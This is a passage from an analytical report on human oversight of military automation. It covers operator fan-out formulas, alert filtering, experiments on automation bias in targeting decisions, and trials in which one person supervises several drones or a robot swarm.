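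Bainbridge suggested a period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. Neither fully solves the problem, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. The most reliable systems may need the most training, since they give operators the least practice. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her point, arguing that the profession's other standard remedies (training, procedures and better design) can, like automation, increase the problems they are meant to reduce. Bainbridge had already noticed this about procedures. A plant trains people to follow them, then relies on their intelligence in situations the procedures can't cover.

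### How many drones can one person control?

Fan-out is the number of robots or drones that one person can control effectively at once. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* set out an early version for ground robots. The usual formula uses neglect time (NT), which is how long a drone can be left alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator needs to bring it back up to that level.

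Each drone goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT. The operator is busy with it for IT and free to help others for NT. The number of drones that fit into one cycle is therefore

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1.

If a drone can be left for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the cycle lasts 150 seconds and one person can control 150/30 = 5 drones. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the operator works every second of every cycle and always turns to the right drone at the right moment.

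Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that a drone spends waiting for help, WT:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

With 30 seconds of waiting before each interaction, the operator in the example can handle 120/60 + 1 = 3 drones. Each drone takes up 30/150, or 20%, of the operator's time, so three drones take 60% and four take 80%. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time, which also gives a limit of three.

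A drone may wait because the operator is helping another drone or hasn't noticed that it needs help. It also waits during the interaction itself, while the operator works out what is wrong and what to do, a delay that the calculation above counts as part of IT. Cummings and Mitchell measured all three delays with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Unnoticed problems caused the most waiting, 264 seconds on average, compared with 82 seconds during the interaction and 35 seconds while the operator helped another drone. When the researchers included waiting in the formula, the predicted number of drones one operator could handle fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software.

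The smallest reduction, 36%, came with software that armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. This is an on-the-loop arrangement, and people using it still failed to notice problems. Another version suggested ways to smooth out busy periods in the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. (Trials with real and simulated swarms give better estimates of how many drones a person can manage.)

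The revised formula is also more a cautious way of counting the operator's time than a description of how queues work. It treats all waiting as time taken from the operator, which is right when the operator has failed to notice a waiting drone. But when a drone waits in a queue, the operator is helping another drone, and the formula has already counted that time.

### When several drones need help at once

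In the simple formula, the drones need attention one at a time. If the times instead vary at random around the same averages, 120 seconds operating alone and 30 seconds of attention, and follow the exponential distribution commonly used in queueing theory, drones sometimes have to wait. With five drones, each waits about 37 seconds on average before the operator gets to it, even though the operator is idle about 20% of the time. The operator is idle when no drone needs help, and that time can't be used later when several need help at once. With three drones, the average wait falls to about 14 seconds.

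Even this is too optimistic, because it assumes that drones run into trouble independently. Crandall and Cummings (2007) state that they assume robots perform independent tasks. But in an ambush, or when an enemy jams a radio link, all five drones may need help at once. The last one then waits 4 × 30 = 120 seconds, which is the longest it can safely be left alone.

Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that switching between different kinds of task also takes time, because the operator has to recall a different situation. This undermines the formula's prediction that better automation lets one operator monitor many more drones. Better automation raises NT, but IT grows too, because an operator who last looked at a drone 50 minutes ago has to find out where it is, who is below it and what has changed. The formula gives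 a fan-out of 101 for drones that can operate unattended for 50 minutes and then need 30 seconds of attention, but 30 seconds will rarely be enough.

Neglect time (NT) also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. A drone may hold its course for an hour without help, while the street under it changes every few seconds. A fan-out of five for flying is therefore a poor guide to how many streets one person can judge.

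### Rare targets and hurried reviewers

Software can watch all the streets and send the operator only the suspicious cases. How useful these alerts are depends heavily on how rare real targets are. Take the same proportions as in the earlier comparison of two operators, 1,000 tracks of which 10 are hostile. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The software flags 95% of the hostile tracks and 2% of the harmless ones:

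- true alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alerts: 990 × 0.02 = 19.8

About two in three alerts are false, although the software classifies about 98% of all tracks correctly. Harmless tracks are so numerous that a small error rate among them produces more alerts than all the real targets.

Suppose a human in the loop now reviews each alert and approves all the true ones. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the machine's errors lets through 19.8 × 0.2, or about 4 wrong targets, so about 30% of the approved targets are wrong. A hurried reviewer who catches 20% lets through 19.8 × 0.8, or about 16, so more than 60% are wrong.

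An 80% catch rate may be hard to reach even with plenty of time. The reviewer often looks at the same image or signal as the software, so if the software misidentifies a farmer's shovel as a rifle, the reviewer may make the same mistake. Catching that error takes a different source of information, such as a nearby patrol or an hour of earlier video. Experiments on automation bias measure how often people catch machine errors.

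Whether the 29 alerts overload the reviewer depends partly on how quickly they arrive. The reviewer has about two minutes for each if they arrive over an hour, but only about 20 seconds if they arrive within ten minutes. The same person may therefore review alerts carefully when they are spread out and rush when they arrive close together.

### What filtering hides

Armies have good reasons to filter information. Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, told a conference in 2026 that "we're drowning with data" (AFCEA, *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, 2026). NATO acquired the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir, in 2025. An Army War College article suggests that staffs could reduce overload by selecting what a commander sees.

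A stricter filter helps in the example above. Suppose engineers raise the software's threshold until it flags only 0.5% of harmless tracks. If its ability to tell hostile tracks from harmless ones (d′) stays the same, it will then flag about 87% of the hostile tracks.

| Per 1,000 tracks, 10 of them hostile | Looser filter (2% false alarms) | Stricter filter (0.5% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks shown | 9.5 | 8.7 |
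| Hostile tracks hidden | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Harmless tracks shown | 19.8 | 5.0 |
| Wrong approvals if the reviewer catches 80% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong approvals if the reviewer catches 20% | 15.8 | 4.0 |
| Time per alert if all arrive in ten minutes | 20 seconds | 44 seconds |

A hurried reviewer with the stricter filter approves no more wrong targets than a careful reviewer with the looser one, but the stricter filter hides more than twice as many hostile tracks. That trade-off may be good for a planned strike but terrible for a base under missile attack.

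Misses are also harder to find than false alerts, because a reviewer can correct a false alert but never sees a track that the filter hid. Spot checks would rarely find a miss. With the looser filter, about 970 of the 1,000 tracks stay hidden and on average only 0.5 of them are hostile, so an inspector would have to look through roughly 2,000 hidden tracks to find one hostile track. Testers can measure misses much more easily by feeding the system known targets.

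Filters also remove detail from the cases they do show. Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One listed the missiles' capabilities and the missions' requirements in detail, and military users said it caused too much work. The other summarised the same information in a graphic and used an algorithm to narrow the choices, but users found it lacked the detail they needed to understand the problem fully. These results were preliminary and concerned planning, but the difficulty is probably worse in identification. Software that ranks people by signs of hostility may omit video of a suspect doing something ordinary, such as selling vegetables, unless it is also designed to look for signs of innocence.

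### An opponent who can plan

Some of these models are too pessimistic about real crews. Mackworth's subjects had a dull task and no stake in it, while a drone crew has colleagues and radio traffic, which may have the same effect as the telephone call in his experiment. Klein and Feltmate warn against applying laboratory results directly to real watchkeeping, which the experiments often resemble only loosely.

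The least realistic assumption in combat is that demands arrive independently, because an enemy can choose when they arrive. The next least realistic is that the error rate is fixed. A 2% false-alarm rate measured on one set of tracks may not hold in a new city, in bad weather or against people who are trying to deceive the software. If the rate doubles to 4%, the looser filter produces about 40 false alerts instead of 20.

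An opponent can exploit both weaknesses together. Suppose the opponent adds 100 cheap decoys to the 1,000 tracks and the software flags half of the decoys. The reviewer now has about 79 alerts to judge and, if they all arrive within ten minutes, less than eight seconds for each.

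## Experiments on following or rejecting machine advice

The figures in the earlier example, in which reviewers caught 80% or 20% of the software's errors, are invented. Researchers measure real catch rates by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. Most of these experiments took place in a quiet room or online, with one task at a time and no danger, so they come closer than any battlefield record to isolating the effect of the advice.

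### Errors of commission and omission

Following wrong advice is an error of commission, and missing something because the machine did not flag it is an error of omission. Either is automation bias only if the operator had the means to do better. An operator who has only a wrong label to go on can't be blamed for relying on it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured two kinds of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave some participants in a simulated flight task an aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events that it failed to announce. They also followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

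The experiments on weapons have concentrated on errors of commission. Some also try to measure algorithm aversion, which is harder because it requires cases in which the person first gave a wrong answer, the machine gave the right one, and the person refused to change.

### Early targeting experiments

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles, and when a new target appeared, someone had to choose a missile for it. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should recommend which missile to use.

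Sixty-four engineering students trained for about an hour and a half, and each then received two problems on paper. A grid listed the missiles and the time left to redirect each one. In one problem, circles beside the candidate missiles showed how the computer ranked them. Half the students received intelligence that made the computer's first choice wrong, because its formula could not take that intelligence into account.

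The students decided significantly faster with the computer's ranking, but not significantly more accurately. They made more mistakes when its first choice was wrong. They spent no longer on wrong rankings than on correct ones, which suggests that few of them stopped to think about the conflict between the ranking and the intelligence.

The evidence for automation bias here is thin. Each student gave only one answer with the ranking, and the extra intelligence may have made the problem harder with or without a computer. The researchers also compared different students using a statistical test meant for paired answers, and they concede that it does not establish cause and effect. They made the cautious decision that the software would find the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, and the operator would choose among them without a ranking.

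In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman had eighteen people make targeting decisions with software that either organised the information or recommended what to do. Reliable software made them faster. When the software was wrong, recommendations harmed accuracy more than organised information did, but only in the more reliable version. A plausible reason is that people stop checking recommendations that are nearly always right. Errors in the less reliable version harmed performance with both kinds of help.

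Cummings and Guerlain describe a similar result from a 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder on pilots flying into icy conditions. Pilots given correct advice did better than those without an aid, and those given wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless the advice is perfectly reliable, a display should show the aircraft's condition and leave the response to the pilot. This rule gives up all the benefit of correct advice, so its value depends on how often the aid is wrong and how much damage a wrong decision does, which is a great deal when a missile is redirected to the wrong building.

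### Random advice about drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger reliance. They ran one experiment with 135 students in a laboratory and another with 423 Americans online. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

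In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot introduced itself as fallible but able to process such images. It couldn't process them, and it disagreed with the participant in half of the rounds, whether or not the participant was right.

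| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct final answers when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The article's averages allow an estimate of how often people abandoned a correct first answer, which it does not report separately. The estimate assumes that 721 first answers were correct in 1,000 rounds of the laboratory experiment in which the robot disagreed. Participants changed 583 answers and finished with 538 correct, a net loss of 183. So 383 changes must have gone from right to wrong and 200 from wrong to right. On this estimate, people gave up 53% of their correct first answers and 72% of their wrong ones.

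The same calculation for the online experiment gives 70% and 62%. These figures can't be right, because Holbrook and colleagues found that people in both experiments kept correct answers more often than wrong ones. The accuracy of first answers may have differed between the rounds with disagreement and the others, so the 53% is also approximate.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The robot's advice was random and deserved no trust, but the participants had little chance of discovering this because nobody told them which answers were correct. Two competent observers who are each right 72% of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, disagree in 2 × 0.72 × 0.28 = 40% of rounds, or about 5 out of 12. The robot disagreed in 6, only slightly more often. Someone who believes that the robot is as good as they are has no reason to prefer their own answer, and the online participants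 rated the robot as more capable than themselves. The participants wrongly assumed that the robot worked. Soldiers make the same assumption about equipment issued by their own service, as Patriot crews did in 2003, but they usually have better grounds for it.

The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of it. Online, people changed their answer 67.9% of the time for a talking humanoid and 65.1% for a machine that gave its opinion in a text box. A plain label on a drone video may therefore be almost as persuasive as a talking assistant.

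More reassuringly, participants in both experiments were less willing to change "civilians" to "enemies" than the reverse, so the robot could persuade them not to strike more easily than it could persuade them to strike. This was true even though participants had been warned in the instructions that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths.

Recalling a symbol is very different from recognising a weapon in a video, and Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. They also had no human adviser for comparison, and people who are unsure of their memory may give way to anybody who contradicts them.

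### A curve from nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) compared human and machine advisers in a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They practised five times with feedback, then judged ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or completely hidden.

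After most first answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was correct. Participants deferred to humans as well as to the AI. They changed their answers more often for the human when advisers were described as well tested, and more often for the AI when advisers were described as still in testing.

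Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from a short quiz, their exposure to the subject and their use of the technology. In the paper's best-known result, their model puts the probability of changing an answer after AI advice at 20% for people with the least background, 25% in the middle of the scale and 16% at the top. They explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In their account, complete beginners distrust the machine, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to check its advice.

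The curve includes changes towards both correct and wrong advice, so it measures reliance rather than automation bias. The low figure for experts could reflect good judgement or stubbornness, though some further evidence favours good judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share who used the algorithm's advice correctly rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

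The expert end of the curve also depends on very few people. About three-quarters of the sample scored below 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The 16% figure is the model's prediction for the extreme end of the scale.

Participants also did little better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, when guessing would give 2.5. A person who is guessing loses no accuracy by following advice, even bad advice, so it is hard to call their reliance a bias. Trained observers could lose much more accuracy by following bad advice.

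### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The main comparison uses only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

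| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Probability of following wrong advice when the advice was wrong, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds counted as "algorithm aversion", as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 229 of 516 (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 (45.1%) |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

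The first two rows both show how often people followed wrong advice, but with different denominators. The unadjusted figures cover all 516 and 1,592 rounds, roughly half of which had correct advice. The adjusted figures cover only the 870 rounds with wrong advice, so they are about twice as high. They also allow for differences in age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and background in AI. Cadets followed wrong advice clearly less often than civilians on both measures, with 95% confidence intervals of 4.4 to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3% for civilians.

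Even the adjusted figures understate the risk for someone who starts with the right answer, because the denominator includes rounds in which the person's first answer was already wrong and the advice agreed with it. If first answers were about as accurate as in the practice rounds, the rate among people who began with the right answer was roughly 8.3 / 0.77 = 11% for cadets and 18.2 / 0.52 = 35% for civilians. The true rates may be somewhat higher, since the practice rounds had no time limit and first answers may have been less accurate under time pressure. Both rates are still well below the estimated 53% in Holbrook's laboratory, where participants had to rely on memory and had nothing on the screen to check the robot's claim against.

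The figures for algorithm aversion are misleading because Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only when a participant switches to it. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, heard the algorithm agree and kept the answer therefore counts as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues use this definition to conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

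Each of the 236 cadets judged five easier aircraft, with a 4 in 9 chance of AI advice each time, which gives about 524 rounds with advice. That is close to the published total of 516, so the total must include rounds in which the cadet and the algorithm agreed from the start. The advice was correct in about 258 of the 516 rounds, and 229 of those, almost nine in ten, were counted as aversion. But cadets who score 77% by themselves should have already agreed with the correct advice in about 200 of the 258 rounds. That leaves perhaps 30 of the 229 in which a cadet refused a correction. The published figures therefore can't support the claim that aversion is more common than automation bias, or that West Point's training leaves aversion unchanged.

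The evidence that cadets had a lower rate of automation bias is stronger, but the cause of the difference is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that education in warfare, decision-making and AI helped, but they did not test this because they had no group of cadets without that education. The cadets were also much better at identifying the aircraft, which may explain the difference, since people who can see the right answer need advice less. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are only a crude measure of skill.

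The civilians took the test in 2022, before chatbots came into wide use, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft takes no technical knowledge and that the average person still knows little about AI. This reply is only partly convincing, because they also theorize that experience with AI changes how much people rely on it. In addition, the cadets all attended one American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets finished the survey.

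The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes beyond the experiment's findings. Horowitz is more careful in the article, saying that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while civilians largely ignored this description. The description did not predict accuracy in this experiment, since the advice was right or wrong at random in both cases, but paying attention to test results is a good habit with real equipment.

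Participants in this experiment could not commit errors of omission, because they either received a recommendation or moved on with no chance to revise their answer. A cadet who resists wrong labels may still overlook a person the software has not labelled.

The advice was also wrong about half the time, far more often than an army would accept. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has used a targeting system such as Maven for months without noticing a mistake may therefore be easier to mislead than a cadet in a 12-minute survey.

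### Showing reasons and uncertainty

Showing people why software made a recommendation can make them more likely to accept it when it is wrong, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that reviews this research. In five experiments with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes the same condition and adds that people working with AI often do worse than the AI alone.

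This condition is hard to meet in target identification. If the software's explanation for labelling a man hostile is that he visited a certain house three times, an operator has to find and watch the footage of all three visits to check it. A link to the three clips would save much of that effort.

An aviation experiment gives some support for showing people how confident a machine is in its advice. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots an aid for dealing with ice in a flight simulator. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw a continually updated estimate of its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates stalled less often and were more willing to reverse a response that was not working.

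US Army researchers are applying the idea to headsets that mark possible threats in a soldier's view. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, by Gardony, Whitig and Okano, describes a threat label combined with an estimate of the algorithm's uncertainty. Such a display helps only if the estimate is accurate. An enemy's decoy may produce a wrong label with high confidence, giving the soldier even less reason to check.

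### Judging before seeing the advice

Designers can also interrupt the habit of accepting advice by making people give their own answer first, imposing a delay, or showing the recommendation only on request. Psychologists call these measures cognitive forcing functions. They reduced over-reliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals, and according to *AI Watchdog* they work more reliably in one-off decisions than explanations do.

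*AI Watchdog* also describes an experiment in which three such measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. The 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. This task is closer to targeting than meal planning is, because it requires people to judge from incomplete evidence whether someone is dangerous.

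*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the measures that reduce over-reliance most are often the ones users find frustrating or cumbersome. If a busy crew had to enter its own judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation, it could enter any answer just to make the recommendation appear.

In all the aircraft and drone-strike experiments, participants had to answer before they saw the advice, and many still abandoned correct answers. No experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so there might have been even more errors without this requirement. But it doesn't protect people who are unsure of their first answer. In Holbrook's laboratory experiment, participants who deferred to the robot had rated their confidence in their first answer at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer.

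The options people have after disagreeing with a machine's advice could matter as much as when they see the advice. Participants in these experiments could not wait for more evidence, although real crews often can. Requiring a crew to hold fire until new evidence settles the disagreement would make better use of the first judgement than only recording it. Researchers could test such a rule by adding a third button, for waiting, to Holbrook's task.

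### Training people to check

J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey directly tested whether training works, which the cadets' results cannot show, in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008). Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. During training, the researchers exposed some participants to failures of the computer and only warned the others that it could fail. The first group later checked the computer's diagnoses more thoroughly, but not enough to remove the risk of following a wrong one. The experiment was small, but it suggests that armies should let operators see their own system fail before they use it in combat.

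Training cannot fully make up for a confusing display. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends qualification standards that require operators to show they understand a system's limits before working with it.

General lessons about AI may be a poor substitute for practice with a particular system. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with some background in AI relied on the algorithm more than people with almost none. A short introductory course could therefore increase reliance, although the survey compared different people at one time and did not test a course.

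## Trials in which one person controls many drones

Participants in the experiments on machine advice made one decision at a time, but air forces want one person to run several aircraft at once, mainly because unmanned aircraft need so many staff.

### The people behind one patrol

The Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, each have a pilot and a sensor operator, who controls the cameras and targeting laser. A mission intelligence coordinator passes information between them and the intelligence staff. The US Air Force organises this work in combat air patrols, each of which uses several aircraft in turn to keep one over an area around the clock.

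One Predator or Reaper patrol took about 170 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*, while a patrol by the high-flying Global Hawk took about 260, including some 160 imagery analysts. Another report in the same magazine gave roughly 180 for a Predator or Reaper patrol. At that rate, the Pentagon's goal of 65 patrols needed about 11,700 people. Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities* reports that they came from more than 30 career fields. The U.S. Air Force's fact sheet, *RQ-1/MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (Retired)*, lists only about 55 people for a system of four aircraft, but that figure appears to cover just those who deploy with it.

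A continuous drone patrol occupies a pilot's seat for 168 hours a week, so it needs several crews. The head of Air Combat Command wanted ten crews per patrol, or 8.5 in an emergency, but had fewer than eight, according to *Air force drone fleet breaking point pilot shortage*, a copy on thevergetoday.pages.dev of a January 2015 article from The Verge. With ten crews, each would spend about 17 hours a week at the controls, and with eight, each would spend 21, on top of briefings and training. To fill the seats, the Air Force took operators out of its schools, which left its training squadrons short of staff.

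GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) found that there were still too few pilots and sensor operators to meet staffing targets. In 2019 the Air Force had 919 sensor operators for 1,277 posts, a gap of 28%, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force doesn't have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says* (2020).

### Simulated drones and missiles

How many aircraft a person can handle depends on how much work each one requires. In one simulation, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three performance measures and their situational awareness fell. Twelve is far more than the three to five drones in the earlier calculations, but these missiles flew themselves and the operator only had to match them to new targets.

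Operators of the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone, had trouble controlling more than one at a time. Some let drones collide or left them in uncleared airspace. They missed or misdiagnosed faults, and found it hard to handle two faults at once. Their pupils widened as they controlled more drones, a sign of greater mental effort.

These tests measured how well people managed aircraft and missiles, not how well they distinguished combatants from civilians. The four-drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell came closer to measuring this, because its drones attacked targets and could hit the wrong ones. The on-the-loop version performed best on several measures, but its drones also destroyed friendly targets more often. Too few people used that version to give a reliable rate for these errors.

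### One pilot, four Predators

The U.S. Air Force tried to need fewer pilots by letting one pilot control four Predators. *Predators fly first four-ship sorties* (U.S. Air Force) describes a pilot attacking a target with one aircraft while the other three fly nearby on standby. Each aircraft still has its own sensor operator. *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006) reports that the system became operational in March 2006 and flew its first sortie over Iraq, and that by that July pilots had controlled up to three aircraft at once.

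Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, as a general explained it, sensor operators in this arrangement could handle simple tasks such as watching a site, and the pilot could take over for an air strike. No one was therefore expected to judge four strikes at once. At the time, the Air Force had one console of this kind, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada.

Having one person control several drones did not become the normal way to fly. In May 2009 the Air Force's chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, said the service still flew each Predator with its own crew and ground station, which he called "a very Neanderthal way of operating" (SatNews 2009). That year, the Air Force's *USAF Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* set the goal of a leaner force with more automation.

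Two students at the Air Force's graduate school, McGrogan and Schneider (2011), then examined the obstacles to having one pilot control several aircraft. For *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, they built a computer model of a Predator pilot's tasks and checked it with pilots of the North Dakota Air National Guard. The model scores how much each task demands of resources such as sight, hearing and thought, and adds a penalty when two simultaneous tasks compete for the same resource. They set 60 as the score above which a pilot's performance may suffer if the load lasts.

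On quiet watches with one or two aircraft, the simulated pilot's workload score was below 25 for 91% of the time and never reached 60. With four aircraft, also on quiet watches, it was above 60 for 21% of the time. When the simulation included an event such as a strike or an emergency, scores regularly passed 100. Much of that workload came from communication, so an autopilot alone would not have removed it.

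The thesis also describes a simulation of how many fewer pilots the Air Force would need if each controlled several aircraft. Two aircraft per pilot cut the number of pilots by 45%, three by 60% and four by 67%. These figures assume that workload sets no limit, which the other model contradicts. They also cover only pilots, so if a patrol has ten pilots among its 180 people, a 67% cut removes about seven, or less than 4% of the total. Some of those seven might still be needed on call, because a prototype ground station had a second seat for a pilot who could take over an aircraft in trouble.

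Crews continued to fly Predators and Reapers one at a time. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, the colonel in charge of drone capabilities later said this "can't happen in the future". He wanted one pilot to supervise a fleet of small, largely autonomous drones, with a human still deciding on air strikes.

Roza (2024) reports in *AFSOC Flies 3 Reapers With One Crew In Shift Towards Near-Peer Conflict* that one crew from Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico controlled three Reapers on 6 December 2023. Pilots had managed at least as many aircraft in 2006, but with a dedicated person behind every camera. The 2023 crew had only one pilot and one sensor operator. If a sensor operator has to serve three aircraft, the person best placed to notice a child near the target may be looking at another street. The flight showed that two people can control three Reapers,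 but not how well they can watch what is below them.

### A swarm of about 100 robots

OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested much larger numbers of drones. Two teams of contractors took swarms of small drones and ground robots to mock towns on American military bases. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied their own team at the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They concluded that one person can supervise a mixed swarm of that size.

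The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and gave orders such as surveying a building. Software then chose suitable vehicles and planned their routes. On the main days the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles and added simulated ones. During one shift the commander used 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated. Fewer were working at once, because drone batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and mock enemy devices kept disabling vehicles.

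To estimate workload, the researchers recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Neural networks turned these signals into scores for mental, physical, speech and hearing load. The researchers combined these scores with a figure for visual load to get one overall estimate every five seconds. They counted an estimate of 60 or more out of 100 as overload.

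| | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|
| Commander 1, seven shifts | 114 of 6,712 (1.7%) |
| Commander 2, five shifts | 263 of 5,469 (4.8%) |
| Both commanders | 377 of 12,181 (3.1%) |
| Commander 2, during 35 minutes in front of visitors | 70 of 432 (16.2%) |

Adams and colleagues give the overall share of overloaded estimates as 3.2%, apparently because they divided the overloaded estimates by the normal ones instead of by the total. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and occurred while the team was struggling with a failing communications network.

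The estimates are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average visual load from a model of a different task, supervising one large drone. Visual load is probably the heaviest part of the job, and an average doesn't show its peaks. The noise meter also failed during every shift. Physical load, by contrast, seems to have been overestimated because stress raised the commanders' heart rates.

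In McGrogan and Schneider's model, a Predator pilot with four aircraft had a workload above 60 for 21% of a quiet watch, compared with about 3% of the time for these commanders with some 100 robots. The two workload scales are related but not identical, so the gap is only suggestive, but it fits the difference between the jobs. The pilot had to fly each aircraft and talk to the people it served, while the swarm commander gave orders to groups.

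The commanders were also unusually well prepared and had plenty of help. Both were developers of the system who had worked on the project for four years. The team wrote mission plans in advance, so that a single command could send out dozens of vehicles. Colleagues changed batteries, acted as safety spotters and looked after the software that assigned vehicles. The team leader often told the commander which building to search next.

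The commanders never had to identify anybody, because DARPA represented civilians, enemies and bombs with printed square codes, which the software looked up in a list. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that software trying to recognise real objects would make more mistakes and might increase the commander's workload. In earlier exercises, the team had found live video of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the connection was limited. Without usable video, a commander has to accept the software's labels without being able to check them against the targets.

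One episode resembled a decision about force. Real and simulated drones were waiting together, and the commander had orders to launch only the simulated ones, since launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew. The commander therefore had to select drones individually instead of letting the software choose, and later said this was one of two situations that felt "red lined". The other was when the vehicles' reported positions lagged by half a minute or more while the commander kept issuing orders. "We were flying blind," the commander said. The work thus became excessive when a mistake could hurt someone and each machine needed separate attention, as is normal in decisions to use lethal force.

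The other OFFSET team, led by Northrop Grumman, reports in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) that one operator commanded more than 150 vehicles at the same exercise. This figure, too, measures how many machines one person can set in motion.

### Small swarms in Ukraine

Ukraine has a more urgent reason to use fewer people per drone. Even the smallest drone can require up to six people to control and maintain, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. In *One pilot, five bombers*, Mukhina (2026) describes how Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, puts one pilot in charge of a raid by five bomber drones.

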